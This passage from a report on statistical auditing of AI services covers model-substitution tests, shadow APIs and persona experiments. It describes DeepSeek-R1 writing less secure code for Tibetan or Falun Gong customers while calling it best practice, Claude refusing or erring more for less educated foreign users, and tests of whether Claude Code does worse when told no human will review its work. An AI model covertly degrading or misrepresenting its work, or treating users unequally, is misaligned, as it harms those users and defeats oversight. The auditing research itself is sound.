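Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, because the sample size formula divides by the square of the difference. Most informal tests are far too small. With 100 runs per arm, a tester would detect a fall from 50% to 45% only about 11% of the time.

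### Pairing by task

Much of the variation in these tests arises because some tasks are harder than others. A tester can remove most of this variation by giving both arms the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. The following invented results come from 1,000 tasks, each run once with the trigger and once without.

| | Success with trigger | Failure with trigger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
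| Success without trigger | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Failure without trigger | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

The success rates are again 50% and 45%. The two runs had the same outcome on 750 of the tasks, so only the other 250, which split 150 to 100, provide evidence of a difference between the arms. If the arms had used unrelated tasks, pairing those tasks at random would have produced about 500 disagreements, split 275 to 225. The gap is 50 in both cases, but chance alone would produce a gap that large less often with 250 disagreements than with 500.

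With pairing, the sum in square brackets becomes the share of tasks on which the arms disagree, minus the squared difference in success rates. The number of tasks needed is then 7.85 × (0.25 − 0.0025) / 0.0025, or about 780, half the earlier figure. Outcomes in the two arms have a correlation of about 0.5 in this example, and a higher correlation would reduce the number of tasks further. Miller calls pairing a "free" improvement for this reason. In a worked example with a correlation of 0.5, he says pairing reduces variance by a third, but his formula gives a half.

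Pairing also controls for changes in load and for updates if the tester sends both requests at the same time. Glasnost had to alternate its flows because simultaneous flows would have interfered with each other, but two requests to a large AI service barely affect each other.

### Repeated answers to the same prompt

It is tempting to get a large sample cheaply by asking a few questions many times. Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts ten times each. That produces 1,000 answers, but answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the variance of the average is larger than for 1,000 unrelated answers by a factor of

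1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5.

The 1,000 answers are therefore worth only 1,000 / 5.5, or about 180 independent ones. Repeating each prompt more often hardly helps, because even with a million answers per prompt, the sample would be worth no more than 200 independent answers. The same 1,000 requests spread over 500 prompts, with two answers each, would be worth about 670.

Miller found the same problem in a standard reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the correlation between questions about the same passage tripled the standard error. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, adds that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Kaplan wrote each question in six wordings and treated the question as the unit of analysis, so 180 prompts counted as 30 units.

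Repeated answers are more useful in a paired test, where both arms use the same prompts. If the trigger lowers success equally on every prompt, the differences in difficulty cancel out. With 100 prompts, ten answers per prompt in each arm, and the same correlation of 0.5, the tester could detect a fall of about 4.4 percentage points with 80% power. With a different set of 100 prompts in each arm, the smallest detectable fall would be nearly 15 points. The advantage shrinks if the trigger affects some prompts much more than others, because the result then depends on which prompts the tester chose.

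### Rare triggers

Some hidden rules may affect very few requests. Suppose a rule affects 0.03% of them, a share that comes from a company disclosure discussed in a later section. The chance that n random requests are all unaffected is 0.9997ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 10,000. A tester would therefore have to send about 10,000 random requests for a 95% chance that at least one is affected. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the share, which comes to at least 750,000 requests for the routing error on Google's cloud.

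Encountering the rule is also much easier than detecting it. If a rule affected 0.03% of answers, and all of those failed while half of the others succeeded, the overall success rate would fall from 50% to 49.985%. Detecting this drop would take about 174 million runs per arm by the two-arm formula.

Aimed probes avoid this problem. A tester who guesses that the rule applies to questions about a certain virus, for example, can compare answers on that topic with answers to equally difficult questions on another. If the rule cuts success from 50% to 10% and every aimed probe triggers it, about 17 runs per arm are enough, though the formula is only rough for such small numbers. If only half the probes trigger it, the success rate in that arm is 30% and the tester needs about 90 runs per arm. As in any paired test, though, the tester has to guess the trigger correctly.

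### False alarms

Testers who do not know the trigger usually try many possibilities, such as ten countries, ten topics and ten kinds of customer. If the service treats everyone the same, each comparison at the 5% significance level still has a 5% chance of a false positive. Across 30 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 30 comparisons, each result must be significant at the 0.17% level. This roughly doubles the sample needed to detect a fall from 50% to 45%, from 1,560 to about 3,160 runs per arm. It usually takes fewer runs to use the 30 comparisons to identify the most suspicious one, then run one new test on it.

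Even a single, well-planned comparison can mislead if discrimination is rare. Suppose testers around the world check 1,000 separate suspicions, 20 of which are correct. Tests with 80% power and a 5% significance level would detect 16 of the 20 real cases and produce false positives in 49 of the other 980. Only 16 of the 65 positive results, or 25%, would then be true. If 100 of the suspicions were correct, that share would rise to 64%. With only 100 runs per arm and 11% power, the testers would find about two of the original 20 real cases among some 51 positive results, so only about 4% would be true.

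Repeating the test removes most of the false positives. If the testers run a second, independent test on each of the 65 positive cases, about 13 of the 16 true positives will test positive again, but only two or three of the 49 false positives will. About 84% of the cases that test positive both times are therefore real.

These figures assume that the tests have a 5% false positive rate, which a tester can check by comparing the service with itself. Kaplan calls this a null test, and it serves the same purpose as twin accounts. In the closest earlier example that Kaplan found, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that two versions of OpenAI's models gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked the same question again. If far more than 5% of null tests are positive, the tester has probably underestimated the noise, for example by counting repeated answers as independent.

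Repeating a test protects against chance but not against a persistent confounder. In August 2025, a customer whose requests kept going to the wrong server could have got the same positive result on two consecutive days. The repeat should therefore use new accounts and, if possible, a different region and week.

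## Tests of whether an AI service runs the model it names

Some AI companies publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. Many other companies host copies of these models and sell access to them. A customer pays for a named model, such as Meta's Llama 3 70B, but the host could save money by running a smaller model or a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits. An auditor who suspects this kind of model substitution can download the published weights, run them on a trusted computer and compare its answers with the host's. This reference copy partly replaces the second log, which EFF had and a chatbot's user lacks.

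Comparing individual answers does not work, because even an honest host's answers vary. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several services at temperature zero, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. The auditor instead has to solve a two-sample problem, which means testing whether a set of answers from the service and a set from the reference could have come from the same probability distribution. The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt, the service gives each possible answer with the same probability as the reference.

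### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced this framing of the problem. The test assumes that if the service runs the reference model, the service's answers should resemble the reference model's answers as much as the reference model's answers resemble one another.

To measure resemblance, the test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. A function like this, which scores the similarity of two pieces of text, is called a string kernel. The test then combines three averages into the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

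MMD = (average similarity among reference answers) + (average similarity among service answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

The following invented answers to one prompt show how it works, with words in place of tokens.

| Source | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | the dog barked | the dog slept |
| Service A | the dog barked | the dog ate |
| Service B | a cat slept | a cat purred |

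Each source's two answers have two words in common. Service A's answers share an average of 2.25 words with the reference's, so its MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 2.25 = −0.5. Service B's answers share an average of only 0.25, so its MMD is 3.5. The true discrepancy is never negative, but an estimate from so few answers can fall below zero by chance. To see how large the MMD can be by chance, Gao and colleagues repeatedly drew two sets of answers from the reference itself and calculated the MMD between them. A service's MMD is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 95% of those values.

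The choice of kernel affects which differences the test can detect and how many answers it needs. A kernel that counts only identical answers could in principle detect any difference, but two 50-token answers are rarely identical, so a small sample would reveal almost nothing. Marking answers only as right or wrong misses differences between models that make different mistakes. Counting the positions where two answers match also misses some kinds of difference, but it needed the fewest answers in the researchers' experiments.

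Those experiments used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, with an average of ten answers per prompt. The median power was 77.4% against copies that the researchers had quantised or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-written). The test also usually detected a copy that they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on 1,000 examples of computer code, even though the prompts had nothing to do with code. It always detected a replacement from a different family of models. But the power was only 75% when Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from the same family. That swap would save a host a lot of money.

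In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies, each serving one of four Llama models. They accepted two common levels of precision as genuine and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. They flagged eleven endpoints, including all of Perplexity's, and each audit cost less than a dollar. In one published example, all three of Perplexity's answers gave the same publisher and year for a book, while the reference model's answers varied. A host running the genuine weights would produce the same pattern if it used a lower temperature than requested.

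All of Together AI's endpoints passed, although the company had said it quantised some models. Either it had not quantised the models tested, or the test did not detect the quantisation. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

### The rank-based uniformity test

A host could notice a customer who sends the same prompt ten times and make sure that those requests reach the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt only once:

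1. The auditor picks 100 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations and gets one answer to each from the service.
2. The reference copy answers each prompt 100 times with the same settings.
3. The auditor scores every answer by how unusual it is for the reference model. At each position, the reference model orders all possible tokens from most to least probable, and a token's place in that order is its rank. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks. A four-token answer with ranks 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0) / 4 = 0.27.
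4. For each prompt, the auditor calculates the share of the 100 reference answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random. If 37 score lower, the share is 0.37.
5. The auditor tests whether the 100 shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the reference model, its answer is a 101st draw from the same distribution. It is therefore equally likely to take any place in the order, and over many prompts the shares spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model tends to produce tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability, which pushes the shares towards 1. A lower temperature pushes them towards 0.

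The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises test, which sorts the n shares from smallest to largest and compares them with n evenly spaced values:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [r(i) − (2i − 1)/(2n)]²,

where r(i) is the i-th smallest share. With four prompts, the evenly spaced values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give an ω² of 0.02, while shares of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.38. Even the second result falls just short of significance with only four prompts, but the same lopsided pattern over 100 prompts would be unmistakable.

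Zhu and colleagues compared their test with the MMD test, giving each 100 requests to the service. They simulated hosts that sent between 0% and 100% of requests to a substitute model, and averaged each test's power over these shares. On this scale, a test that cannot detect substitution scores about 0.05, its false positive rate.

| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 4-bit copy | 0.64 | 0.63 |
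| Mistral, 4-bit copy | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma, 4-bit copy | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama, 8-bit copy | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral, 8-bit copy | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma, 8-bit copy | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Model with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

The rank test and the MMD test both easily detected jailbreak prompts, which are instructions that make a model ignore its safety training, but neither could reliably detect 8-bit copies. The rank test was better than the MMD test at detecting completely different models and fine-tuned models. It often detected fine-tuning after a single pass through 500 training examples.

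There is less evidence that the test works against a host that diverts suspicious requests to the genuine model. The prompts look like normal traffic, which should make them hard to recognise, and the test keeps some statistical power when only part of the traffic goes to the substitute. However, the simulated hosts chose that part at random. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try the test against a host that knows how the test works and could send the genuine model the prompts most likely to reveal the substitute.

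The paper reports results for four live endpoints at three companies, although it refers to five live models. The researchers ran the rank test many times on each endpoint and counted how often it reported a difference. As a negative control, they ran the same models on a different type of chip, and the test reported a difference 6% to 9% of the time. For Llama, the test reported a difference 96% of the time at Nebius and 99% at Novita. For Gemma at Nebius, the rate was 31%. This is below the researchers' 50% cutoff but about five times the control rate, so a small difference is likely.

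For Mistral at Hugging Face, the MMD test reported a difference every time, but the rank test did so only 19% of the time. The results differed because each answer was missing a space at the start. The MMD test compared characters position by position, so the missing space shifted every later character out of line. When the researchers put the space back, the MMD test's rate fell to 21%.

### Simple checks and partial substitution

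A simpler test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues found that models typically gave only their family and developer, such as Gemma and Google, and answered questions about size or quantisation correctly less than 5% of the time. Answers from other models also became unreliable when a hidden system prompt said that the model was Llama.

Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style did no better at detecting quantisation. Earlier research had found that such classifiers could tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, but when Cai and colleagues trained them to distinguish original models from 8-bit copies, their accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing.

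Standard benchmarks were not much help either. On a general knowledge test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. An auditor would need over 150,000 questions per arm to detect a gap that small with 80% power, according to the sample size formula for unpaired runs.

A host can also use a substitute model for only some of its answers. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from an 8-bit copy of a large Llama model into the original's answers and applied the MMD test. When 20% of the answers came from the copy, the test's power fell to about 5%, no better than chance. The loss of power is partly unavoidable because a service that gives genuine answers 80% of the time is nearly the same as an honest one, but a host with millions of customers could still save a lot of money this way.

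Cai and colleagues consider specialised hardware the most robust solution. Some recent chips can certify which software and weights they are running, and in a trial with 64 simultaneous requests, certification reduced throughput by less than 3%. This method works only if the host agrees to use it, so it is not a black-box test.

### What a positive result means

A significant result from either test means that the service's answers differ in distribution from those of the auditor's copy. The host may have swapped the model, but it may also have quantised it, used a different temperature, added a system prompt or used a different chat template (the fixed text and markers that software puts around each message before the model reads it). Even an extra line break in the template can change the model's output probabilities. These differences are common. *Forty Questions* (2026) cites an audit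 called IRIS that could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same model.

Quantisation did almost no harm to Llama 3 70B's general knowledge, but in Cai and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B scored 20.4% on a set of maths problems and its 8-bit copy scored 15.2%. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the MMD of two endpoints and the difference in their accuracy on coding tasks. An auditor who wants to know whether customers are worse off therefore has to measure quality separately.

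*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) built the harmless explanations into the null hypothesis. It listed 16 to 19 acceptable ways to run each model, with different temperatures, precisions, system prompts and penalties for repeating words, and a service should fail only if its answers fit none of them. When the researchers recalibrated the MMD and rank tests to this standard to avoid false accusations, neither had any power to detect a host that substituted 10% of 200 answers.

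One method detects when a service answers some requests with a different model. Such substitution adds a few very odd answers, whereas an unusual setting shifts all the answers slightly. The method first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, which accounts for most of the shift. It then counts the answers that are still highly improbable for the named model. In one set-up, acceptable settings could leave up to seven such answers in 200, so the method flagged a service only if it found at least eight.

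With 200 requests, the method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. With short answers, the method detected it 33% or 42% of the time, depending on which company supplied it. With long answers from the developer's own platform, the method hardly ever detected it.

The false positive rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 commercial endpoints that the researchers considered honest. They judged honesty from the providers' documentation and a brief check, so if one of the 26 was cheating, the method's failure to flag it would have counted as a success. The false positive rate also depended heavily on the list of acceptable settings. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties off the list, the method flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits with short answers.

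### Tracking changes through token probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer, usually as logarithms. These probabilities contain much more information than the text. If a token's probability falls from 60% to 58%, an auditor would need thousands of answers to notice the change from the text alone, but could see it directly in the probabilities.

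In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used log probabilities to monitor services without a reference copy of the model. They sent the single letter "x", requested one token in reply and recorded the log probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens. Batching and hardware differences make these values fluctuate, so they averaged each token's log probability over one period and compared it with the average over another. They then used a permutation test to check whether the average size of the change across all the tokens was larger than the usual fluctuation would produce.

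In laboratory trials, the method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. Testing one endpoint every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers had no independent record of what had changed, and their attempts to get one mostly failed. When asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and at least one of the 37 changes was probably superficial, because the tokens' names changed but their probabilities did not.

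Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, returned these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore developed a version that needs only text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable first token. At temperature zero, rounding errors can tip the tie either way, so the first token varies when the prompt is repeated. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which the prompt always gets the same token, and an auditor can detect the change from this loss of variation.

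These prompts are easy to find. The researchers sent random one-token prompts three times each, kept those that got more than one answer, and found at least one on 78% of 131 endpoints. To check for a change, they sent five such prompts three times each. A prompt that is still evenly tied has a 1/4 chance of getting the same token all three times. The chance that this happens for all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

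Monitoring 53 endpoints for 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January, the company had started redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. A customer whose software kept requesting the old name could still easily have missed the substitution.

### Closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their leading models, so nobody outside these companies can run a reference copy. This makes the rank test impossible, because it needs the reference model's probabilities for every token. A two-sample test is still possible, but both sets of answers have to come from services the auditor does not control.

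| Samples compared | What a difference can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller and official service | The reseller is not passing on the official service unchanged | Anything the official service does to everyone |
| Two groups of accounts | The service treats the groups differently | Any treatment that both groups get |
| Two regions | Users' location affects the answers they get | Whether policy or hardware is the reason |
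| Two dates | Something changed between them | Anything that changed before the first date |

Auditors have mostly made the first of these comparisons. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to leading models, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 187 academic papers that had used such services. On a test of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service but only about 37% through each of three resellers. Of 24 endpoints at those resellers, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers with the typical answers of known models. The researchers caution that a lower score does not identify the model that produced it, and that even a match with a different model does not prove what the seller intended.

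*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheaper test, which repeatedly asks a model to pick a letter, number or colour. Models differ in how often they choose each option, which helps to identify them. An audit uses five questions and 250 requests and costs less than five cents. The test detected most complete substitutions among 16 models, including closed ones. For some models, however, a minor change of settings also caused a positive result, and Miao and colleagues note that the test alone cannot distinguish such a change from substitution.

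Comparisons between dates are the easiest to make, because the auditor needs only one account and a stored sample. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) showed that simple text features were enough to distinguish five OpenAI models from one another. But a change over time usually affects every customer, in which case it is not differential treatment. To learn whether a company treats some customers worse than others, the auditor has to compare accounts over the same period.

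None of these studies did that, but their methods would work with one adjustment. The MMD test's usual calculation treats all answers as independent, but answers from the same account may not be. The auditor should therefore use several accounts in each group and swap whole accounts, instead of single answers, between the groups in the permutation test, as Datta and colleagues did with browsers.

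If a company switches to a weaker model only for questions about viruses, a test that uses snippets of Wikipedia will probably miss it. With public weights, the auditor can compare the service with the reference model separately on virus questions and on other questions. A failure only on virus questions would suggest such a switch but not prove it, because some prompts are more sensitive to harmless changes than others. For example, Fireworks' version of Llama 3.1 8B passed Gao and colleagues' test on Wikipedia snippets but failed it on coding and general chat, perhaps because quantisation affects those tasks more. With a closed model, comparing accounts would reveal the switch only if it applied to some accounts and not others, because otherwise all the accounts would get the same weaker answers.

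## Experiments that change only the user or the stated purpose

Comparing accounts can expose an operator that treats some customers differently, but an AI service can also react to details in a request, such as the user's job, halting English or the stated purpose of a piece of code. A tester can find out whether such details affect the quality of the answer by sending the same task with two different descriptions of the user or the purpose. This is a paired test in which the description is the suspected trigger. It needs only one account, as long as each request starts a new conversation and the service's memory is off.

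A language model processes every word it receives, so a new description of the user may change its answer even if nobody has set a rule about that kind of user. Tests of internet connections mostly avoid this weakness in the design. Wehe could disguise a video by inverting its bits because a network normally delivers scrambled data like any other data.

### Education, nationality and names

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara put short biographies in front of multiple-choice questions. They used 1,000 science exam questions and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. One biography described a Harvard-educated neuroscientist from Boston, and another Alexei, a man from a Russian village who had little schooling and wrote broken English. A control run had no biography.

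On TruthfulQA, all three models tested (GPT-4, Claude Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B) were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than in the control run. Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreigners, compared with 3.6% in the control run and 3.0% for less educated Americans. In the control run, Claude correctly answered that nuclear bombs release more of their energy as heat than conventional ones do. When a user named Alexei asked the same question, Claude declined to discuss explosives and suggested talking about fishing.

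Alexei and the neuroscientist differ in many ways, so the researchers also wrote matched biographies that differed only in education. These are the shares of science questions that each model answered correctly.

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
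| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy was 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the more educated one, but the gap between the two Americans was only 2.4 points. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed with any of the biographies. Llama's fell with all of them, and it fell further for the more educated American than for the less educated one. A tester who had compared only the less educated American with the control run would have blamed education for a 14-point drop, when adding a biography was apparently enough to cause it.

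In another experiment, the researchers varied the user's sex by changing only the name. Averaged over highly educated American, Iranian and Chinese users, Claude answered about 79.5% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly for men and 77.4% for women. Nationality had no consistent effect. Compared with the control run, Claude did worse for highly educated Iranian users but better for highly educated Chinese users.

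A gap of 25.5 points over 1,000 questions is far too large to be due to chance. However, the matched test used only one biography for each combination of education and nationality, so the result may depend on how that biography was worded. Checking this would require more biographies rather than more questions.

Role-play may also explain part of the gap. The prompt was a first-person biography followed directly by the question, and some of Claude's published answers are in the voice of the villager. One begins in broken English and says that people "in my village" do not worry about investments. Claude seems to have continued the character instead of replying to him, and an uneducated character would naturally get science questions wrong. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures and that people rarely introduce themselves this way, but point out that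 a chatbot with a memory may already have such details about its users.

These experiments do not suggest that any company intended the differences. One likely cause is prejudice in the training data, and another is training on human ratings. Raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, which would teach a model to tell less educated people what they expect to hear.

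### Tests on newer models

Researchers have since run related tests on newer models, with mixed results. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, varied the quality of the English in real requests for help with writing, without adding biographies. They produced 190,911 versions and collected answers from 34 open-weight models. The least fluent requests got substantially worse answers than the most fluent ones. The models mirrored a request's vocabulary and rhetorical quality, but not its spelling mistakes. A model can therefore serve less fluent writers worse merely by matching their style, without identifying them as foreigners.

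*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports a milder effect in five open-weight models. Stating an identity changed the pronouns that the models used and the length of their answers, but it did not weaken their safety warnings.

The closest thing to a paired test for language is *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), which compares four models on 433 engineering questions in both Persian and English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 0.2 points less accurate in English, while Grok 4 was 2.5 points more accurate. The overall difference was not significant, although the data could not rule out an English advantage of up to six points for Grok 4. Many individual answers changed with the language, but about equally often in each direction, and only five questions changed in the same direction for at least three of the four models. Screenshots of questions that a model got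 right in only one language would therefore not, by themselves, show that it favors that language.

The result for Persian may not apply to other languages. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 with human participants and found that the pattern of accuracy across languages differed between models. GPT-4o did about as well as people in Spanish, as did DeepSeek-V3 in Italian, but people did better than the models in nearly every other case.

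### Choosing queries to save money

Testing every combination of trait, language and topic soon becomes expensive. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, reduced the cost by using earlier answers to choose each new query. Their method, BAFA, applies to services that give each text a score, such as hate speech detectors.

It estimates a gap in AUC, a standard measure of how well scores rank things. Here, the AUC is the share of all possible pairs of one hateful and one harmless comment in which the hateful comment gets the higher score, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If a detector has an AUC of 0.90 for comments about one religion and 0.76 for comments about another, the gap is 0.14.

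BAFA starts with a large pool of texts whose correct labels the auditor already knows, and proceeds as follows:

1. The auditor gets the service's scores for a small sample that covers both groups.
2. The auditor trains two small language models to reproduce those scores to within a set tolerance. One model makes the gap between the groups as large as possible, and the other makes it as small as possible.
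3. The auditor sends the service the texts on which the two models disagree most.
4. The auditor adds the new scores and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the two gaps are close enough together, then takes the midpoint as the estimate.

Suppose the two models produce gaps of 0.20 and 0.06 after the first round. Both fit all the service's responses so far, so the auditor can only estimate the gap as about 0.13, give or take 0.07. The auditor would learn little from a text that both models score alike. But if one model scores a text at 0.9 and the other at 0.2, the service's score will contradict at least one of them and narrow the range.

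Hartmann and colleagues compared this with stratified sampling, which draws texts at random from each group. They counted the queries each method needed before its average error fell below a target.

| Service | Target error | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech detector | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech detector | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
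| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest reduction in queries, a factor of 41, comes from a favourable case. The researchers had built the hate speech detector with a large bias of about 0.14, and it was from the same model family as the two models BAFA trained. The number of queries needed by stratified sampling was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1,268 to 7,652. The reduction was a factor of five with GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model that guessed people's occupations from their biographies. There the gap between men and women was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap. BAFA was also less accurate than ordinary sampling for roughly the first hundred queries to GPT-4.1-mini.

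The biographies described real men and women, who differed in more than their sex, so this was not a paired test. BAFA measures the size of the gap between groups the auditor has already chosen and can't identify its cause. But the researchers expect the same approach to work for any property an auditor can score, which could include the effect of a changed description.

### Code for politically sensitive customers

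In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, by varying the customer instead of the person typing. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and changed only the system prompt, which told the model that it generated code, for example, "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They sent each task five times with each of 121 system prompts, including one with no added description, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another language model then rated the security of the code from 1 to 5.

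With no trigger words, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50% relative to the baseline. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied.

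Customers can see a refusal, but they may not notice insecure code. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 wrote payment software for a financial institution in Tibet that exposed secret values and was not valid code, yet it described the software as following PayPal's "best practices". It had produced a secure version when the request did not mention the Tibetan institution.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it appears. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each description. If the baseline also came from 250, the difference is about 2.2 standard errors, which would be significant for a single planned comparison but not after correcting for 120 comparisons. Several topics the Chinese government considers sensitive had the same effect, which is more persuasive. The published comparison also changes two things at once, because the baseline mentions neither Tibet nor an industrial control system.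 CrowdStrike tested "based in the USA" as a location but did not publish the rate for an industrial control system there, which would have separated the two effects.

The rating model could also introduce errors. It agreed with a human on whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 randomly chosen answers, which is good enough if its mistakes are unrelated to the trigger. But code for a Tibetan customer may well contain the word "Tibet", and the rating model could itself be biased by such words. Removing them before rating the code would address this.

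CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights on its own, without DeepSeek's app or API, so no router, filter or account flag could have caused the difference. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine how the difference got into the weights, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for particular groups. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to comply. That training could have taught the model to associate names such as Falun Gong with something bad, and the association could then have made its code less secure as an unintended side effect. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour unexpectedly changes its behaviour elsewhere.

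### The stated purpose of the code

In November 2026, after users accused Anthropic's Claude of sabotaging machine-learning work, Xinya Du of the University of Texas at Dallas tested whether the stated use of the code made a difference. Du (2026), in *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?*, gave Claude Code the same tasks with three framings:

- The plain framing added nothing to the task.
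- The training-data framing told Claude that its code would become training data for a new model.
- The unreviewed framing added that no human would review the output.

The first version of the study covered 295 sessions, all with Claude Opus 5.5. Most used KernelBench, a set of tasks in which the model writes kernels (small programs that run calculations on a graphics chip). Claude had to replace part of an AI model written in PyTorch, a standard programming library, with faster code that computed the same numbers. The other task was to fix a single bug that Du had put into nanoGPT, a small program for training a language model.

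In *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*, Zafar (2026) points out that the scoring ignored everything Claude wrote about its own work. A kernel passed only if it compiled, gave correct results on fresh random inputs and ran faster than the original. For nanoGPT, Du ran the repaired program and checked that its error fell within the range for the version without the bug.

The first kernel experiment seemed to support the accusations. The pass rate was 92% with the plain framing and 69% with the unreviewed framing, a relative fall of 25%. But the experiment used only eight architectures (designs of the code to be replaced). When Du repeated it with 36, the relative fall shrank to 7%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude-Sabotage*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 25% worse to 11% better, so there may have been no difference. The training-data framing also did worse than the unreviewed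 framing in the larger experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each added sentence made Claude's work worse.

However, the rerun does not show that the framings were equivalent. Of the 295 sessions, 81 were on nanoGPT, leaving an average of about 36 for each framing in each kernel experiment. If the tasks were unpaired, a tester would need about 490 sessions per framing to detect a fall from 90% to 84%, a relative drop of about 7%.

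The rise in effort was more consistent. In the first kernel experiment, measures such as running time and the number of tool calls (uses of other software) rose by 42% to 62% with the unreviewed framing. All 81 nanoGPT sessions ended in the same successful repair, but the average number of turns rose from 4.8 to 5.7. The median session still took about a minute and a half.

Extra effort could have lowered the pass rate, because each kernel session had a 20-minute limit. Cornelißen reports that 39% of sessions with the unreviewed framing hit the limit, compared with 5% of the plain ones. *Sabotiert Claude beim Coden?* (Schock, 2026) gives similar figures of 36% and 6%. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic blamed these interrupted sessions for the gap in quality. Five of the seven interrupted sessions that had already saved a kernel still passed, but a session that had not saved one could not pass.

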